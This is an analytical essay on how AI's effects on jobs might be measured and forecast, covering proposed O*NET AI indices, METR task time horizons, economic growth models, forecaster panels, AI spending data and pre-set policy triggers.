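O\*NET may soon have official AI scores, and Putka and colleagues wrote their June 2026 review to work out how the program could produce them. Fifteen of the studies they covered defined AI by its capabilities, and four defined it by records of how people use it. Only one, by Shao and colleagues, defined it as agents that plan their own work and use software tools.

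Putka and colleagues found problems with every source of scores. Workers know their jobs but may not know what AI can do, while AI experts have the opposite problem, and averaging their ratings doesn't supply the missing knowledge. Usage records come mostly from chatbots, which show only a small part of what AI can do. Job advertisements are more current than O\*NET, but employers write them partly as marketing, and many may not describe the job fully.

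The indices that Putka and colleagues propose fall into four groups of four:

- **Knowledge and skills:** whether AI has the knowledge and skills that an occupation needs, and which of its listed skills involve AI.
- **Tasks:** whether AI can automate or augment each task, and the occupation's tasks taken together.
- **Behavior beyond the listed tasks:** the same questions about things like mentoring new colleagues.
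- **The whole job:** whether AI can automate or augment all of this at once, judged both from O\*NET's description and from job advertisements.

Separate scores for automation and augmentation would fix one of the main faults of existing indices. The proposed definition of automation also suits agents, since it describes AI that chooses its next step and acts without human approval. Scoring an occupation as a whole could account for tasks an agent can do in sequence, which an average of task scores can't, but a single overall judgment is harder to check than twenty separate ones.

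Several language models would each give the ratings more than once, and the program would average them. Disagreement among the ratings would show how uncertain each score is. The program could repeat the ratings whenever AI or the job descriptions changed, and publish the old scores to show the trend. Putka and colleagues also want researchers to state in advance which indices should agree with each other and with earlier research, so that they can't explain away awkward results afterwards.

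Averaging won't remove mistakes that all the models share. The Remote Labor Index's AI judge scored newer agents far too high, and although rating a task description is different from judging finished work, it would be sensible to test the official ratings against what agents actually accomplish. None of the 16 indices would measure how much people use AI, partly because the program would rather not depend on data that a company could stop publishing. Putka and colleagues also don't explain how to combine the scores to make a decision, such as what a student who finds that an occupation scores high on both automation and augmentation might conclude.

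Workers and employers would still decide most of what counts as work in the official indices. Indices that use job advertisements could detect new human jobs sooner than O\*NET's file of emerging tasks does, but they would miss work that agents do from the start, because no employer advertises a vacancy for it. O\*NET does not list each occupation's behavior, such as mentoring, so Putka and colleagues suggest having language models write those lists. A similar method could draft lists of work that only agents do, but Putka and colleagues don't propose this, and they mention a model of job performance designed for agents only as a future possibility.

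## Forecasting without a list of jobs

The task lists and tests built for agents still depend on work that someone has already done. Some forecasters work without a list. They extend a trend in what AI can do, model the whole economy, ask panels of people, track how much work AI does and what it costs, or decide in advance how to respond if certain numbers change. These methods vary a lot in how well they can cover work that no person has done before.

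### The length of task that agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known trend in AI capability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task it can finish with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need, not how long the agent takes.

METR uses software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can grade. It pays skilled people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that a few very slow attempts don't distort much. Each agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve:

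$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b \log_{10} T$$

Here $T$ is the human time, $p$ is the agent's chance of success, and $a$ and $b$ are the fitted numbers. The 50% horizon is the value of $T$ at which the left side is zero. If $b$ is large, $p$ falls sharply as tasks get longer.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If it keeps doubling at that pace from 40 hours, it will pass 4,000 hours, or two years of one person's work, within 24 months.

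The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress at the current pace, so such an error matters less for a forecast than its size suggests.

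Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the earlier progress may therefore have been easier than it looked.

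A long horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a week of anyone's job. METR's human testers start each task without background, like a new hire, and the tasks are tidier than most real work. Horizons also vary by type of work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites METR's finding that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when the agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio still holds, a 40-hour horizon would shrink to between 24 minutes and an hour.

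Epoch AI's article also tries a simpler approach: a worker picks real tasks from the job and estimates when AI will do them well enough to use. The writer gave even odds that AI could rebuild a complicated interactive website by late 2027, move an article from a draft to two publishing platforms by mid-2028, and write a publishable article by about the end of 2028. The writer expects to move on to whatever AI still does badly, so these dates don't predict the end of the job. The writer also assumed that horizons would reach about one day by the end of 2026, but they reached about a week.

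### When nobody has a human time to measure

METR's method relies on timing people who have finished the task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who tested the task for errors. In May 2026 it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update adds tasks that would take people far longer. Longer tasks soon become expensive to time. At \$100 an hour, one attempt at a 4,000-hour task would cost \$400,000, and METR would need several successful attempts.

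Some achievements have no human completion time to measure. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Nobody had solved it before, so there is no successful human attempt to time, and an estimate of "fifty years" or "never" would add nothing to the curve.

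How well a time horizon covers work without human precedent depends on why nobody did the work before:

- If nobody would pay for it, METR can pay someone to do it once. A small tool that no software team found time to build has a perfectly good human time.
- If it was too large for a workforce, the horizon misses most of what is new about it. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Anthropic's search for enzymes consisted largely of short inspections that many agents did in parallel, so it would score as much shorter than its total size suggests.
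- If it exists only because agents do, a person can usually do one piece of it, such as grading one agent's program. The horizon again leaves out how many pieces there are.

Raters' judgments can sometimes replace completion times as a measure of what AI can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new tests of AI, and that its own researchers scored the tests and judged none of them useful. This kind of evaluation doesn't need a completion time, but it does need raters who can recognize good work, which is difficult when the work is unlike anything they have seen.

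### Rising tides

METR's curve is steep, so as models improve, they can go from almost always failing at a task to almost always succeeding within a short time, which would leave workers little warning. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) call this a crashing wave and contrast it with a rising tide, in which AI gets steadily better at tasks of every length.

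The MIT researchers started from O\*NET tasks and used GPT-4 to select those on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They wrote two realistic examples of each task, and five models answered each example. People with experience in the job then rated the answers from 1 (start again from scratch) to 9 (better than a typical worker). An answer succeeded if it scored at least 7, meaning a manager would accept it without edits as just good enough. The results cover more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings.

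Making a task ten times longer lowered a 60% success rate by only about 8 percentage points. In most groups of occupations, length made no detectable difference. Success averaged 47% on legal work and 73% on the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

A flat curve makes the time horizon a poor summary. On these figures, doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by about 2 points, so a model that gets 2 points better doubles its horizon. Mertens and colleagues estimate that between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the task length at which the best models succeeded half the time rose from 3–4 hours to a week. But the same models failed on 30% of one-hour tasks, and that failure rate matters much more to an employer.

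If the trend continues, AI will succeed on 80–95% of these tasks by 2029. Mertens and colleagues regard this as a fast scenario because it assumes progress doesn't slow, and they expect near-perfect results to take several more years. Employers may also take much longer to adopt the systems. The raters only saw answers to written examples, so the study doesn't show whether an agent could find the right files or notice that the request was wrong.

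AI probably changes some kinds of work suddenly (crashing waves) and others gradually (rising tides). METR's tasks include long debugging jobs in which one mistake ruins the result, while a long report can contain a few weak pages and still be acceptable. A forecaster would expect sudden changes in work like debugging and gradual ones in work like report writing.

The study fixes one of the main weaknesses of exposure scores because people with relevant experience judged actual output. But its tasks come from O\*NET and its raters come from existing jobs, so it can't cover work that nobody has done.

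### Models of the whole economy

Economists who build growth models start with total output and work out what happens when machines can do more of the work. One such model, Epoch AI's GATE, is built around a feedback loop. Investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI do a larger share of tasks. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more investment.

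The forecast depends largely on how much computing power it takes to automate the next task and how far the tasks that people still do hold back the rest. Small changes in the second assumption produce very different forecasts. Suppose an economy needs equal amounts of two kinds of work and half its people do each. If AI makes one kind free, everyone can move to the other, and output doubles but then stops growing. If customers will accept more of the free kind in place of the scarce one, output can keep growing.

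GATE has more than forty parameters, and Epoch AI's website lets people enter their own values. That makes the model useful for finding out what someone's beliefs imply, but much less useful for predicting a date. An Epoch AI article that forecast the future of one job relied on time horizons and judgment instead of GATE.

The economist Pascual Restrepo, who developed the theory of displacement and reinstatement with Daron Acemoglu, has a simpler model with a stranger conclusion. It concerns a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can if it has enough computing power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, summarizes Restrepo's paper, *We Won't Be Missed*. The argument runs as follows:

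1. Computing power keeps growing, and enough of it can replace any human skill.
2. Some work is a bottleneck, which means that the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Producing energy, advancing science and defending the country are examples. Other work is supplementary, such as hospitality, crafts, customer support and economics research.
3. Owners of computing power use it where it is worth most, so they eventually automate all the bottleneck work. They may leave much of the supplementary work to people.
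4. An employer won't pay a person more than it would cost to replace them with computing power.
5. From then on, growth comes from adding computing power, and people's share of income falls toward zero.

The fourth step determines wages. Suppose replacing an hour of a hotel receptionist's work takes 10 units of computing power, and each unit could earn \$4 in fusion research. The receptionist can then earn up to \$40 an hour. If better algorithms cut the requirement to 2 units, the receptionist still keeps the job but can earn only up to \$8 an hour.

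Labor's share of income falls because human brains would supply only a tiny fraction of the economy's computing power. Restrepo estimates that all human brains together perform about $10^{18}$ operations per second and that the economy might eventually have the capacity for $10^{54}$. Even if people earned much more than today, their pay would be a negligible part of total income.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer, because they could always go back to producing things without AI. That holds only if they keep access to the land, energy and equipment they would need, and owners of AI might outbid them for all three. The argument also doesn't apply to individual workers. If sudden improvements in algorithms set the pace of automation, some workers' pay would fall abruptly while those whose tasks AI couldn't yet do would earn a temporary premium.

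The claim that much work may never be automated also seems too strong for jobs that AI can imitate cheaply. Restrepo counts customer support as supplementary, yet companies are already automating it, because answering a question takes little computing power and the savings are immediate. The argument is more convincing for live performance or hospitality, where imitating a person well could cost a lot.

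Growth models can cover work without human precedent because they count output whether or not people have ever produced it. Some of Restrepo's bottleneck work, such as defending the planet against asteroids, hardly exists as an occupation today. But the models treat work as a quantity, so they can't identify which new work agents will do. Many also start with a fixed set of tasks, all done by people, so they can't include new kinds of work.

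### Asking panels of forecasters

People can forecast an outcome without a model of how it comes about. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent attempt in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the public. The survey took respondents eight hours on average.

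Participants forecast economic growth, productivity, inequality and the labor force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one). They gave one forecast based on everything they expected and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, compared with 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow.

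| Group (median forecast) | GDP growth, late 2020s | GDP growth, late 2040s, if AI progress is rapid | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 | Participation, 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 61.0% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 5.3% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 62.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.4% | 4.5% | 62.0% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

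US labor force participation was 62% in February 2026, and an aging population would lower it even without AI. To separate the effect of AI from that of aging, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' 2050 forecasts under the rapid and slow scenarios. The difference is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million lost jobs.

The uncertainty around the medians is large. For 2050 with rapid progress, the economists' combined range is about 45% to 65%. Most of the disagreement was about how very capable AI would affect the economy rather than how soon it would arrive, so better forecasts of AI's abilities would leave most of the disagreement about jobs unresolved.

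Participants also predicted which of 43 groups of occupations would grow by 2030. Economists expected growth in personal care and health work and decline among clerks and machine operators. Their predictions had no relationship with the 2023 exposure scores. The test is weak, because each person saw only ten groups and jobs grow for many reasons. Even so, economists who spent hours on the subject evidently didn't expect exposure to determine which jobs grow.

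Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited finished the survey, and parts of it are already dated. In its slow scenario for 2030, AI completes half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. METR's time horizon passed a day in 2026, although freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks and the scenario requires AI to be as cheap and reliable as people.

Todd's scoring of past forecasts suggests this pattern is common. Over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like a Millennium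 problem was about 2054.

Forecasts about the economy have done better. Most people expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. The record is a reason to expect faster AI progress than panels predict, but not more job losses. Todd chose which forecasts to score, including his own, so they aren't a random sample. They also cover a short period, and if an economic effect arrives late, forecasts of no effect will look correct until then.

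Panels may soon become much cheaper. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a statistical tie between ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots, though the top four individuals were all human. Someone could ask AI forecasters hundreds of questions about agents every month. The most important questions here are conditional, such as what happens to participation if AI progress is rapid, and Alexander considers it an open question whether AI can handle them.

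A panel of forecasters can make predictions about work that humans have never done, as long as someone thinks of a question about it and a way to settle that question. Labor force participation and GDP reflect the effects of such work on people whether or not anyone has named it.

### Counting spending, use and income

Statisticians can track how much AI does instead of predicting what it will do. The Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they use AI, but the answers are only yes or no. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) recommends following three kinds of measure: how capable and reliable AI is, how much the earliest adopters use and spend, and whether wages, output and job postings suggest that AI is helping workers or replacing them. Ramp, which handles companies' expenses, already publishes an index of their AI spending, but the index covers only Ramp's own customers.

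AI spending is most informative when compared with payroll. If a company's AI bill rises and its payroll falls while it sells the same amount, AI is probably replacing people. If the bill rises and payroll doesn't change, the company may be buying work that it used to leave undone. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached an annual rate of \$100 billion by July 2026. US employers pay well over \$10 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so this revenue is less than 1% of US payroll, even though it includes sales abroad and to consumers.

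Spending on AI has an advantage over counts of tokens or agent-hours because it shows that someone thought the work was worth paying for. But when AI gets cheaper, spending understates growth in the amount of work. If a company gets ten times as much work done for the same bill, its spending stays the same. Tracking use as well would show the growth.

Both measures include all three kinds of work without human precedent, since companies pay for computing power whatever they use it for, but neither separates that work from work people used to do. A survey could ask the companies in a spending index what share of their bill goes to work they would otherwise have paid people to do. The answers would be rough, like Anthropic engineers' estimates of what would have happened without Claude, but a rough figure from thousands of companies would be far better than none.

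A falling human share of all work does not necessarily predict job losses, because total work can grow. Suppose people in an economy do 90 hours of work and AI does the equivalent of 10. Later, people do 100 hours and AI does the equivalent of 300. The human share has dropped from 90% to 25%, even though people are working more than before.

Total pay can rise even when labor's share of income falls. It equals value added times labor's share, so if that share falls from 60% to 50%, value added has to grow by 20% to keep total pay the same. If value added grows by 30%, total pay rises by about 8%, which at unchanged wages means about 8% more jobs. If it grows by 10%, total pay falls by about 8%. In Restrepo's model, labor's share falls almost to zero, but total pay is higher than before AGI.

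A falling labor share is a warning about who receives the gains from AI, but judging whether jobs are at risk also requires looking at growth. The US labor share was already falling before language models existed, so a further fall would not be enough to show that AI was the cause.

### Deciding on the response in advance

None of these methods is reliable enough to plan a retraining program around a single number. *AI Exposure Scores* recommends preparing for several scenarios and deciding in advance which signals would trigger each response. A government then needs to recognize which scenario is occurring, which is easier than predicting it. The review gives no thresholds for these signals, but the forecasts by Karger and colleagues can be used to sketch some.

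Participation alone would be a bad trigger. In the pandemic it fell from 63.3% in February 2020 to 60.1% in April, for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. What distinguishes rapid automation from a recession is that people leave the labor force while the economy grows quickly. If AI progress is rapid, economists expect participation of 59.3% and annual growth of 3.3% by 2030, compared with 61.0% and 2.5% overall. A rule could therefore combine the two:

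| Participation, three months in a row | GDP growth over the past year | Likely cause | Response prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | Any | Gradual change, or none | Small trials of retraining and wage insurance |
| Below 60% | Above 3% | Automation without enough new jobs | Wage insurance across the country |
| Below 60% | Below 1% | Recession | Ordinary unemployment support |
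| Below 60% | 1–3% | Unclear | Investigation before choosing |

Wage insurance covers part of the lost wages when someone loses a job and has to take a lower-paid one. Tawil suggests that researchers design and test it now, since even people who expect slow change think some jobs will decline.

The rule responds to harm to workers whether or not the AI work that caused it had a human precedent. But it responds late. With about 270 million adults, a fall in labor force participation from 62% to 60% means about 5 million fewer people in the labor force. Some of them would have retired anyway, but many would have needed help sooner.

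Hiring of young people in exposed occupations would be an earlier signal. Tracking it requires an exposure index, which is a reasonable use for one because the index only has to identify which occupations to watch. But early signals are noisy, and a government that spends money responding to false alarms may ignore a later warning that is correct. Setting a lower threshold for cheap responses than for expensive ones would reduce that risk.

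### Five questions for the end of 2028

Forecasts improve when people can check them, and each of these methods can produce a question that someone could settle within two years:

1. **Capability:** By December 1, 2028, will METR report a model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert 1,000 hours? At the current pace the answer is yes, with about seven months to spare. The question should also specify what happens if METR stops publishing horizons because it can't time people on tasks that long.
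2. **Growth:** Will US real GDP grow by more than 3.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2028? A yes would fit GATE's feedback loop, though one good year could have other causes. A no would count against the most explosive versions of the loop.
3. **Panels:** Will US labor force participation be below 61% in October 2028? A straight line from 62% in February 2026 to the economists' median for 2030 gives about 61.3%. The same panel should also answer on the assumption that the first question resolves yes, which would show how much it thinks capability matters.
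4. **Spending:** Will the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic exceed 5% of US wages and salaries by the third quarter of 2028? It would have to grow more than fivefold from its July 2026 level. A follow-up survey could ask business customers how much of their spending replaced paid work.
5. **Triggers:** Before December 2028, will participation stay below 60% for three months in a row while GDP grows by more than 3% over a year? The panel's medians suggest that this is unlikely. A government could still publish the rule now, so that nobody has to argue about the threshold after the numbers come in.
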